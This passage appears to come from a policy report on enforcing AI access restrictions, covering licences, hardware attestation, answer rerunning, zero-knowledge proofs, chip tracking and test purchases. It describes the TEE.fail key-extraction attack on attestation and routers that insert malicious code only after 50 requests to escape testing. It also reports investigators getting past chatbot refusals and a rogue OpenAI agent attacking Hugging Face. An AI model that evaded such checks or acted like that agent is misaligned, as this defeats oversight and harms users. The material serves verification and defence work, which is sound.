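Some developers deliberately give up control by publishing the weights, often on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. RAND points out that securing particular copies of such a model no longer has any value. The developer's remaining means of control is the licence, which may allow almost anything or ban particular uses. For example, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that Google's licence for its Gemma models bans using them for pornography and requires anyone who passes on the model to include the terms.

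A flow-down term works only if each developer in the chain copies it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often developers do. They collected the licence details of 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face, then chose 9,112 popular models and searched for them on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They kept only projects whose code ran a model rather than just mentioning it, which left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models.

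The team then compared each model's licence with the licence of the project that used it. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's terms by the team's rules. In 85% of these violations, the model had a licence written specifically for AI models and the project had adopted a permissive one. Only 0.4% of projects using models with such licences kept the restrictions.

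The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a violation. Under two older sets of rules, designed mainly for ordinary software, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links were violations. Jewitt and colleagues counted more because many AI licences require a project to include the model's terms even if the project's own code has a different licence. A programmer whose code only downloads the model from Hugging Face might argue that he isn't passing it on. Some people also label their models with the wrong licence, and the study left out companies that keep their code private.

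Even a perfect count of missing terms would not measure forbidden use. It would count a harmless recipe app that left out Gemma's terms as a violation but miss a pornographic chatbot that included them. The study does show that the terms often disappear before they reach end users, who are unlikely to follow restrictions they haven't been told about. The team's software could suggest a compatible licence for 86% of the violations, so carelessness or confusion probably caused many of them.

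In November 2024, Reuters reported a clearer breach. Chinese researchers, some of them from Chinese military institutes, had used Meta's Llama 2 to build a tool for answering military questions. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. But Meta had no account to close and could not withdraw the model. The public knows about the tool because its makers published a paper about it.

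A website that hosts models can partly enforce a licence by removing models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes Hugging Face removing models related to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and notes that its staff cited the underlying project's licence to justify a removal. Removing a model stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies.

### The case for publishing anyway

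Customers of a closed model depend on its developer. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, its customers could do nothing, while someone running a published model on their own machines would have been unaffected. People with their own copy of a model can also keep hospital records or trade secrets away from an outside provider. Researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and academics in China don't have to buy access from a relay.

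Open-weight models can help defenders too. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to contain an attack by a rogue OpenAI agent in summer 2026. A closed model's safeguards may stop it from helping a defender analyse an attack, as OpenAI conceded when it introduced its vetted-access scheme for security work.

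The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that it can't be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can warn people, but it can't take the model back or add a classifier to the copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also raises the concern that open-weight models are easier to manipulate. The risk depends on the model's abilities, and is small for one that writes mediocre essays. Publishing a model that can break into most companies would give every attacker a permanent copy.

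### What a publisher can still claim

A publisher can honestly state what its licence forbids and that it will act on breaches it learns about. If it also runs the model for paying customers, it can refuse to serve some of them, although they could download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

A developer that has released a model's weights can't honestly claim that the model is unavailable in a particular country, or that no army uses it. It also shouldn't present trained refusals as a lasting restriction, since users can train them away. It could say that it left certain material out of the training data, and an auditor could check this in its records, but a user with the right data could add the missing knowledge.

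A publisher can make its strongest claim about access restrictions for models whose weights it has not released. A laboratory that publishes a small model and keeps a larger one on its own servers can still restrict access to the larger one, and an assessor can examine how well it guards those weights. Governments, too, can restrict access only to unpublished models. If China restricts foreign access to its best models, as its commerce ministry discussed in mid-2026, the restriction cannot cover those that its laboratories have already published.

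## Hardware and mathematical proof of what is running

An assessor who has inspected how a laboratory guards its unpublished weights still doesn't know which model the laboratory's servers are running, or whether the safeguards are on. Even the developer may not know this when its model runs in a private deployment that sends back no traffic data.

### Attestation step by step

Say a bank runs a closed model on its own server, under a contract that requires a misuse classifier and a log of every request. The developer can't see the traffic, but the server can send the developer an attestation, which is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what software the server is running.

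The server's processor holds a secret key that is meant never to leave the chip. The chip's maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. Changing even one line of the classifier would change the hash. The developer sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash, so the bank can't reuse an old signature. The developer checks the signature and compares the hash with the value it has approved. If both checks pass, the server started with the approved software.

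An AI server needs a second report because the model runs mostly on separate AI chips. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, an Intel processor produces the report on the software, and the Nvidia chip produces one on itself. The Nvidia chip releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the evidence passes verification, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

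The measurement taken when the server starts may not cover the weights, which often load later. The approved program can hash the weights and refuse any that don't match the expected hash. The developer could also encrypt the weights and send the key only to a server with an approved measurement, so the bank wouldn't get the key if it removed the classifier.

A regulator could make the same comparison without seeing the bank's prompts or the weights. But a matching hash proves little unless someone has read the code behind the approved value and confirmed that the classifier and the log work. Each software update also needs a new approved value. To keep the reviews manageable, the developer could put the classifier and the log in a small, rarely changed program that every request must pass through.

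The bank could still delete log files after the program has written them. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one, removing an entry leaves a hash that doesn't match. The program would also have to send the latest hash to the regulator regularly, since the bank could otherwise delete the most recent entries without being detected.

The monitor for Claude Gov, the military version of Claude, gave prompts risk scores that Anthropic never saw. Attestation could have shown Anthropic that the monitor was running with the agreed settings, and the same software could have signed a monthly count of high scores. The department would have had to agree to both.

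### What the chips can't guarantee

Cloud providers already offer attestation as part of confidential computing, mainly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud operator. Under confidential computing, Nvidia's chips run heavy computation at close to normal speed, but moving data in and out is slower, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). Using attestation to prove to a regulator that a model's safeguards are running is still mostly a research topic. *PAL\*M* (2026), for example, develops ways to attest properties of large models.

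*The Serialized Bridge* also found that on servers where several AI chips work together, as the largest models require, customers can't yet get signed evidence about the software that controls the connections between the chips. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation also doesn't cover Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. A developer that used those chips as well as Nvidia's could prove what was running for only part of its service.

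Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that places a small device between a server's processor and its memory to record the data passing through. They used these recordings to extract the keys that sign attestations. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with the keys can run AI work without any of the protections while the server still passes Nvidia's attestation.

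*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the core of the operating system. A rogue technician at a cloud company might struggle to meet both conditions, but the bank could do so easily because it owns the server. Attestation is therefore weakest in a customer's own data centre, where the developer needs it most, unless someone seals the machines and inspects them.

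The verifier also has to trust the manufacturers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's protections work as described and that Intel's verification service is honest. A government that distrusts American chip makers would have little reason to accept their certificates.

### Rerunning a sample of answers

A verifier can also check the answers instead of the machine. The provider saves a sample of requests and answers, and the verifier reruns the requests with the declared model on trusted machines. The verifier can't just check whether the new answers match the saved ones, because the same model often answers the same request differently.

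Some of this variation is deliberate, since models usually choose each token partly at random. The provider can save the seed, a number that determines the random choices, so that the verifier can repeat them. The rest comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model that always took its top-scoring token gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs.

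The paper's own method prevents one early difference from affecting everything after it. The verifier runs the model on the provider's whole answer and calculates which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the provider's preceding text. If the provider's token is the same, the gap is zero. Otherwise, the gap is how far the provider's token scored below the model's choice, including the random part of each score. When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs. Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it because the model can process a finished text all at once.

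Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They measured detection at false-alarm rates of up to 1%, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The method scored above 0.999 with just 300 tokens when a provider secretly rounded the weights to 4 bits to save money. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler saving, in which the provider stores the model's working memory of the conversation less precisely. By contrast, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that classifiers that saw only the text did no better than chance at telling 8-bit versions from the originals.

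The method worked less well when the honest runs came from a mixture of chip types, because the threshold then had to allow for more variation. On the largest of the three models, it couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness. Using the same kind of machine as the provider solved this problem.

As with flagged accounts, a 1% false-alarm rate matters if the forbidden answers are rare. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each, and an undeclared model wrote 100 of them. The test would flag nearly all of those 100, plus about 99 answers from the declared model. An honest provider would get only about 100 flags, so the regulator could be confident that something was wrong but wouldn't know which answers were affected. The cause might also be an innocent bug. One at Anthropic kept Claude from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into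 answers to English prompts, and it went unnoticed for weeks.

A second version of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detected the 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but a provider could evade it by generating an answer with one model and then running the text through the declared model to produce the right record. This would cost at least as much as generating the answer with the declared model, so it wouldn't save money, but a provider might do it to hide which model it had supplied to a forbidden customer.

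To check an answer, the verifier needs the model's weights, the full prompt and the seed. For a closed model, a regulator would probably have to use trusted machines on the developer's premises, and it could not check answers for customers whose requests and answers aren't stored. The provider also must not choose which answers are checked. It could send the regulator a hash of every request and answer at the time, and the regulator could later pick at random which ones to see.

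Some researchers try to remove the variation instead of allowing for it. *EigenAI* (2026) makes the model's calculations repeatable to the last bit, so any mismatch is suspicious. *LLM-42* (2026) checks tokens before the user sees them and redoes those that don't match. Karvonen and colleagues warn that exact comparison works only if the provider and the verifier use the same software and the same type of chip. Their software works with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and they have used their software to spot-check companies that serve one of Meta's open-weight models.

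### Proving an answer mathematically

With a zero-knowledge proof, a customer could check which model produced an answer without having the weights or trusting a chip maker. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that makes such proofs. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one exact set of weights, and then attaches a proof to each answer.

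Roughly speaking, the provider records every intermediate result of the calculation and turns the record into polynomials, which are formulas such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5. The rules of the model's arithmetic become an equation between polynomials. The equation holds for every value of *x* if the record is right, but even one wrong result makes the two sides different polynomials, which can agree at no more than *d* values if their degree is *d*. With a degree of one billion and 2⁶⁴ possible values, a false record would have at most a one in 18 billion chance of passing a check at one random value. The customer can therefore check a few values instead of repeating the whole calculation. The provider also mixes in random numbers so that the values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

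Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reported that the only earlier system to prove this model's answers needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single chip. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported that this takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

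Sable, a rival system described by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, handles longer requests on smaller models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
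| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads aren't directly comparable, because each team measured against a different way of running its model. Sable's proofs leak some information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open-weight models. Maverick is probably the largest model with detailed published overheads, though *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's biggest models have more weights than Maverick.

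According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser standard. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding would make exact proofs impractical. The top-ranked token differs from the normal model's at 7% to 9% of positions in FlashProve's version and at about 14% in Sable's. A provider would have to serve customers the whole-number version or accept that some answers would fail an exact check even when it had run the right model.

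Song proposes proving random samples of the normal model's calculations instead. But by default, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take more than six times as many samples. Song's full proofs so far cover only small models.

Proving every answer would take far too much computing for a popular service. Proving a random one in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9% to the chip time, based on FlashProve's overhead. The provider would have to fix its answers before learning which ones to prove. Most of this work is still research. One start-up, Attestable, launched in August 2026 with early test results and $20 million in funding, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

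According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to enforce a rule that providers serve only approved models. The proofs would be less useful for the restriction on Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. If the weights are identical, a proof about the weights can't show which of the two a customer is using. Rerunning answers has the same weakness unless the verifier also reruns the safeguards. Attestation can cover both the weights and the safeguards.

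### Locating a chip by signal delay

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that attestation identifies a genuine chip but does not show where it is. Location matters to the US government because smugglers move AI chips to China despite export controls. A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing the signed reply.

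The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds is much less informative, because the chip could be 6,000 kilometres away or nearby on a congested network, but it might justify sending an inspector. The method assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's key and left a different device in Singapore to answer.

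*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that timed signals backed by physical inspections were the most practical approach. CSET expected them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at significant but feasible expense, and warned that policymakers had given too little attention to their shortcomings. It recommended letting companies try different methods before the government required one. It also wanted an independent organisation to run the servers, since a chip's owner or seller might have reason to hide a bad result.

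No US law yet requires these checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or timed signals. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

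Even a perfect location check wouldn't affect the chip-rental business described earlier, because a chip in Malaysia can pass the check while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet.

### Undeclared machines and unknown users

A provider could attest 1,000 servers and run another 50 undeclared ones with the safeguards removed. A cautious customer can protect itself by refusing to send anything to a server without a valid attestation. But an excluded user may be willing to use an undeclared server, so a regulator can't rely on customers to report it. The regulator could compare the chips that a provider bought with those in its attested servers and investigate the difference. This would miss chips bought second-hand or under another company's name, as well as a stolen model running on someone else's hardware.

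None of these methods establishes who is sending a request. A developer could attest a program that accepts only requests carrying a credential from an identity-checking company. That would prove that the program required the credential, but not that the person sending the request was its rightful owner. The methods also don't establish what a request is for, since a defender and an attacker can send the same one.

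The outsiders who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment reached the real model. If Anthropic had attached to every answer a mathematical proof of which model produced it, the proofs for the outsiders' answers would also have been valid.

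## Test purchases and statistical sampling

A developer can find out how often ineligible customers get access by running test purchases, in which a tester applies, with permission, for access that the restriction prohibits. For Anthropic's ownership rule, the tester might be a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent. Unlike the customer files, the result is outcome evidence, because it shows whether the check rejects a company that it should reject.

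### Shopping for an untraceable company

The best-known tests of this kind come from finance. Criminals use shell companies, which have no real business, to hide money, so under international rules, firms that set up companies for clients must identify the companies' real owners. In a project called Global Shell Games, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers to see whether the firms obeyed.

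Around 2010–11, researchers sent more than 7,000 emails to almost 3,800 firms in the names of 21 invented consultants. They asked what forming a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. If a reply didn't mention documents, they asked again. They approached each firm twice, at least three months apart, to make it less likely to notice the test. They counted a breach if the firm was willing to form the company without any identification.

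*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8.7% of approaches worldwide ended in a breach and about 60% got no reply. The breach rate therefore depends heavily on whether unanswered approaches are counted. In the United States, 274 of 2,996 approaches (9%) produced an offer with no questions about identity, but that is 42% of the 660 approaches that got a reply. The 9% figure is more useful for estimating how many emails a criminal would have to send, and the 42% figure for judging the firms that reply.

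The researchers also calculated the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one such offer, which is 1/*p*, where *p* is the breach rate per approach. The average was about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD and more than 25 in offshore centres, despite their worse reputation.

When the team repeated the study in 2020–21, the breach rate was 10%. Many countries had tightened their laws on company ownership since the first study, with no visible effect on the breach rate. Findley and colleagues were cautious about the comparison because the two rounds sampled different pools of firms.

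The team also varied the customers' profiles. Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that, outside the United States, consultants from a rich country with little corruption got an offer without identification 8.7% of the time. Consultants from a very corrupt country who worked in government procurement got one 8.9% of the time, so the firms hardly distinguished between the two groups. The rate fell to 5.4% for customers whose profile suggested terrorist financing, partly because more firms ignored them.

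In a follow-up study of banks, the researchers incorporated 12 real shell companies and approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that the banks differentiated only marginally, if at all, between risky and harmless customers. About a third of the replies that asked for more documents didn't specify that these had to identify the company's true owner. An AI developer that checks the passport of a firm's representative but never asks about shareholders likewise doesn't establish who owns the firm.

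### Covert orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are supposed to screen their customers and the sequences they request, because some could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) placed covert orders with 38 suppliers, with law enforcement's knowledge. Thirty-six suppliers shipped, and only one of them asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work.

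Several weeks after the police were supposed to have spoken to the suppliers, the team tested eight American firms again, and all eight shipped. Even a sample this small can support a strong conclusion when every order ships. If the true chance of a firm shipping were below about 69%, all eight would ship less than 5% of the time.

The shipments were legal, so the study measured how little voluntary screening prevented. It couldn't establish why most of the suppliers shipped, though several told the researchers afterwards that they had recognised the sequences but would lose customers if they delayed legal orders. Better software would help suppliers that fail to recognise dangerous orders, but those that recognise them and ship anyway probably need a law that also binds their competitors.

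The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned a broader programme of tests for 2024 and 2025, which would use customers with different attributes and be designed in consultation with suppliers and law enforcement (EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*). EBRC (2025) recommended to the US government that trusted third parties run such tests. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in January 2026, would include adversarial testing "at random intervals" in audits of DNA suppliers.

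### Undercover tests of AI companies

No comparable test of whether an AI developer turns away forbidden customers seems to be public. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, ran the closest official exercise, but it tested what AI models would help with rather than who can get an account. The tests were covert, and GAO published the results on 18 November 2026. Investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging infrastructure. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four refused at first, but that in under 12 hours per platform the investigators obtained information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack.

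The researchers who audited relays bought access from unauthorised sellers to find out what those sellers delivered, so their results don't measure how often OpenAI or Anthropic refuses an excluded customer who applies directly. The journalists who reported on Ant Group and ByteDance established that Claude's ownership rule had failed, but they didn't measure how often it fails either.

### Designing a programme

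A developer could run test purchases itself, but it would also decide when to stop testing and which results to publish. An outside firm hired by the developer would have some incentive to please it. A regulator, or a laboratory that the regulator appoints and pays, would have less reason to make the results look better than they are.

Testers need written permission because they will break the developer's terms. A few senior people at the developer have to know about the programme, but the staff who review applications should not know which ones are tests. If testers buy through AWS or an integrator, that company has to agree as well. Resellers could agree to test purchases in their contracts, much as they accept audits.

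The testers should also be real members of the excluded group wherever possible. A programme could register real companies whose ownership breaks the rule, as the bank researchers did with their 12. This avoids forging documents, but the programme then can't measure how many forgeries get through. Sanctioned people are harder to imitate lawfully because selling to a real one may be an offence, so testing that restriction would need the government's cooperation.

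For the ownership rule, some test companies could be owned by a Chinese parent directly and others through a holding company. The programme also needs similar companies with owners in supported countries for comparison. If the developer refused 95% of the forbidden companies but also 90% of the permitted ones, its check would barely distinguish between them.

Testers have to define a breach before they start. A good criterion is that the restricted model answered a request. Opening an account is a weaker one, because the developer may close the account before anyone uses it. If testers buy access through a reseller, they would also need to confirm which model answered. They should record how long each account stayed open and how much output it received, since an account that stays open for a month is far more useful to a distiller than one closed within an hour.

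Test requests should be harmless, so that the programme doesn't cause the damage it is meant to prevent. But harmless requests contain little that the developer's monitoring could detect. The results will therefore be better evidence about checks on who the customer is than about monitoring of use.

To keep the tests unannounced, the programme can spread them over a year and avoid details that would let a reviewer connect them. Staff may know that tests take place, but not when. The programme can report ordinary breaches in batches, because a reviewer who hears about each one the next day may learn to recognise the testers. It should report a gap in the protection of a model like Mythos 5 before the batch is complete.

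After a breach, the developer should work out whether nobody asked about ownership, whether staff accepted a false or incomplete answer, or whether they saw the problem and approved the customer anyway. It then gets a deadline to fix the cause, after which new testers try again, because the developer could pass a repeat test by blocking the original testers. Edison and colleagues gave the DNA suppliers more than 90 days' notice before publishing, which is a reasonable model. The published result should include the number of attempts on each route, since the number of breaches means little without it.

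### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a check wrongly admits a share *p* of forbidden applicants. It stops each one with probability 1 − *p*, so if the attempts are independent, it stops all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 2%, 50 attempts have only a 64% chance of finding a failure, while 149 attempts have a 95% chance.

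The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean attempts, which is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), which equals 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* clean attempts, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
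| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is under 1%, but no number of failed attempts can show that nobody gets in. If six of the 300 succeed, the best estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

This rate is the share of *attempts* that succeed, so it doesn't give the number of forbidden customers who already have access. That number also depends on how often people can try. If the checks fail 1% of the time, an applicant needs 100 attempts on average to get an account. An operator who wanted 25,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June, would need roughly 2.5 million attempts, which a developer should notice.

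### Routes, repeated profiles and evaders who adapt

A sample in which no attempt succeeds is evidence only about the sales routes it covers. If testers made all 300 attempts through Anthropic's own sign-up page, the results don't show whether the restrictions hold for customers who come through AWS.

Spreading the 300 attempts in proportion to traffic doesn't solve this. A route with 5% of the traffic would get 15 attempts. Even if it wrongly admitted 18% of forbidden applicants, it would refuse all 15 about one time in 20. The average over all routes would also hide the weakest one, which evaders will look for.

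The programme needs about 300 clean attempts per channel to claim "under 1%" separately for direct sales, AWS, Google, Microsoft and integrators, or 1,500 in total. Each claim still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all five are right, the programme needs about 460 clean attempts per channel, or 2,300 in total. There may be thousands of integrators, so testers would have to pick them at random. The shell-company researchers faced a similar limit, since they could approach only the firms they had found.

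The formulas also assume that attempts are independent. Global Shell Games came fairly close to meeting this assumption because its emails went to thousands of separate firms. A developer has one sign-up system, and an automated check may treat identical applications identically. A programme might, for example, use 10 invented types of company 30 times each. Statisticians adjust for such repetition by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of attempts per type and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and a clean result supports a ceiling of around 15% instead of 1%. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to only 10. Varying the applicants would therefore help much more than submitting more applications.

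The most troublesome assumption is that future applicants will resemble the testers. Someone the developer refuses can change something and apply again, and an experienced reseller knows more about getting past the checks than a tester following a script. If no tester gets in, that is good evidence that the developer stops people who apply in the ways the testers did, but little evidence that it would stop a skilled operator. Penetration tests are more informative about skilled operators. A programme could also let some testers retry after each refusal and record how much time and money it took them to get in, if they did, though the results would apply only to people about as skilled as the testers.

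Companies under test can adapt too. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free API routers, which are services that forward requests to models from several companies. Nine inserted malicious code into the instructions that models sent back, and two did so only under certain conditions. One waited until it had handled 50 requests, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. A test of 20 requests would always have missed the malicious code, so repeating it 300 times would not have helped. Wu and colleagues likewise assumed in their relay audit that an operator might behave differently if it recognised a test.

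### Planted credentials

Liu and colleagues also sent login keys for their own AWS accounts through the routers to see whether anyone would use them. Seventeen of the free routers, about 4%, used the keys. The share that would misuse a customer's keys is probably higher, because the test would have missed any router that stored them for later.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups where people trade access. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4. The researchers also set up poorly protected relays of their own. Other people found these relays and routed about two billion tokens through them.

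This shows strong demand for unauthorised access, but the token counts don't measure how much of that access occurs, because a free key in a popular chat group may attract people who would never pay a relay.

A developer can also use planted keys to measure how much misuse its detection system catches. Nobody has permission to use these keys, so anyone who does is a known violator, and the developer can count how many of them the system detects. Suppose it plants 200 keys without telling the monitoring team, strangers use 120 of them, and the team flags 30 of those within a month. The catch rate for this kind of misuse is then 25%. The developer can do the same calculation with testers who get accounts, though the catch rate would probably be higher for customers who behaved more suspiciously than the testers did.

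Planted keys need a spending limit because the developer pays for the computing. The decoy relays raise a more awkward problem because strangers' data passed through the researchers' machines, including 99 login credentials from 440 sessions with OpenAI's coding tool. A developer that copied the method would need rules on what its staff may read and how soon they must delete the data.

### Estimating the accounts that nobody found

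Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A developer can do the same with two lists of illicit accounts, an approach called capture–recapture. If its own list has *n*₁ accounts, an outside list has *n*₂, and *m* accounts are on both, the estimated total is:

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

Suppose the developer has found 5,000 illicit accounts, an outside list holds 1,000, and 400 are on both. The developer has then found 40% of the accounts on the outside list. If its 5,000 are also 40% of all illicit accounts, the total is 12,500. The two lists together contain 5,600 different accounts, so about 6,900 are on neither. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by roughly 1,000 either way.

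The outside list might come from a security company that scans for relays, from a cloud provider, or from a payment company that has noticed many accounts using the same cards.

The estimate is reliable only if being on one list doesn't make an account more or less likely to be on the other. Accounts on one list are usually more likely to be on the other, because careless operators are easier for everyone to find. The lists then overlap too much, and the estimate is too low. If another 10,000 accounts were so well hidden that they could never appear on either list, the true total would be 22,500, but the formula would still give 12,500.

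The bias can also go the other way. If most accounts on the outside list were on AWS, which the developer can't inspect, only 100 might be on both lists. The estimate would rise to 50,000, mainly because the lists covered different places.

Errors in the lists can also skew the estimate. If 200 of the 1,000 outside accounts belonged to innocent customers whom the developer had rightly left alone, its real catch rate would be 400 out of 800, and the estimate would fall to 10,000. Both lists should cover the same period, since relays replace accounts as developers ban them. The developer must also use the list it had before it saw the outside one. If it had already searched for the scanned addresses and banned the accounts it found, some of the overlap would come from copying the outside list.

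A third list can help detect these problems. If the developer's and security company's lists give an estimate of 12,500, but the developer's and payment company's lists give 30,000, at least one pair is probably not independent. The developer should then publish both estimates and explain how each list was compiled. Agreement between the estimates would be more reassuring, although all three lists could still miss the same well-hidden accounts.

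## What regulators can demand and what a false claim costs

A developer can use test purchases to measure a breach rate, but it has little reason to publish an embarrassing one unless the law requires it to. The main AI laws in the EU and the United States mostly require developers to describe their procedures, and they punish developers for false statements about those procedures.

### The EU's rules for model providers

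The EU's AI Act regulates providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Claude's provider is Anthropic, not AWS, although AWS sells access to the model.

The Act's annexes list the usage policy among the information that providers must give to companies that build on their models. The software firm with the document-search tool is therefore entitled to know Anthropic's rules, but these duties don't require the firm to tell Anthropic who its customers are. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel the firm can use to report Anthropic for breaking the model rules, but Anthropic can't use it to report the firm.

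The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. *Recital 115*, which explains the security duty, mentions unauthorised access and model theft.

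None of these duties requires a provider to exclude any particular person or group. An access restriction matters under them mainly when the provider relies on it to control a systemic risk. The limit on Mythos 5 probably qualifies, because Anthropic reserves the model for approved organisations to keep it away from attackers. The ownership rule is harder to bring under these duties, because a regulator would have to argue that it also reduces one of the risks the Act covers.

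Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The part most relevant to access, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. A signatory that relies on such a measure to keep a risk acceptable has to assess how well the measure works, taking into account how far people have got round it.

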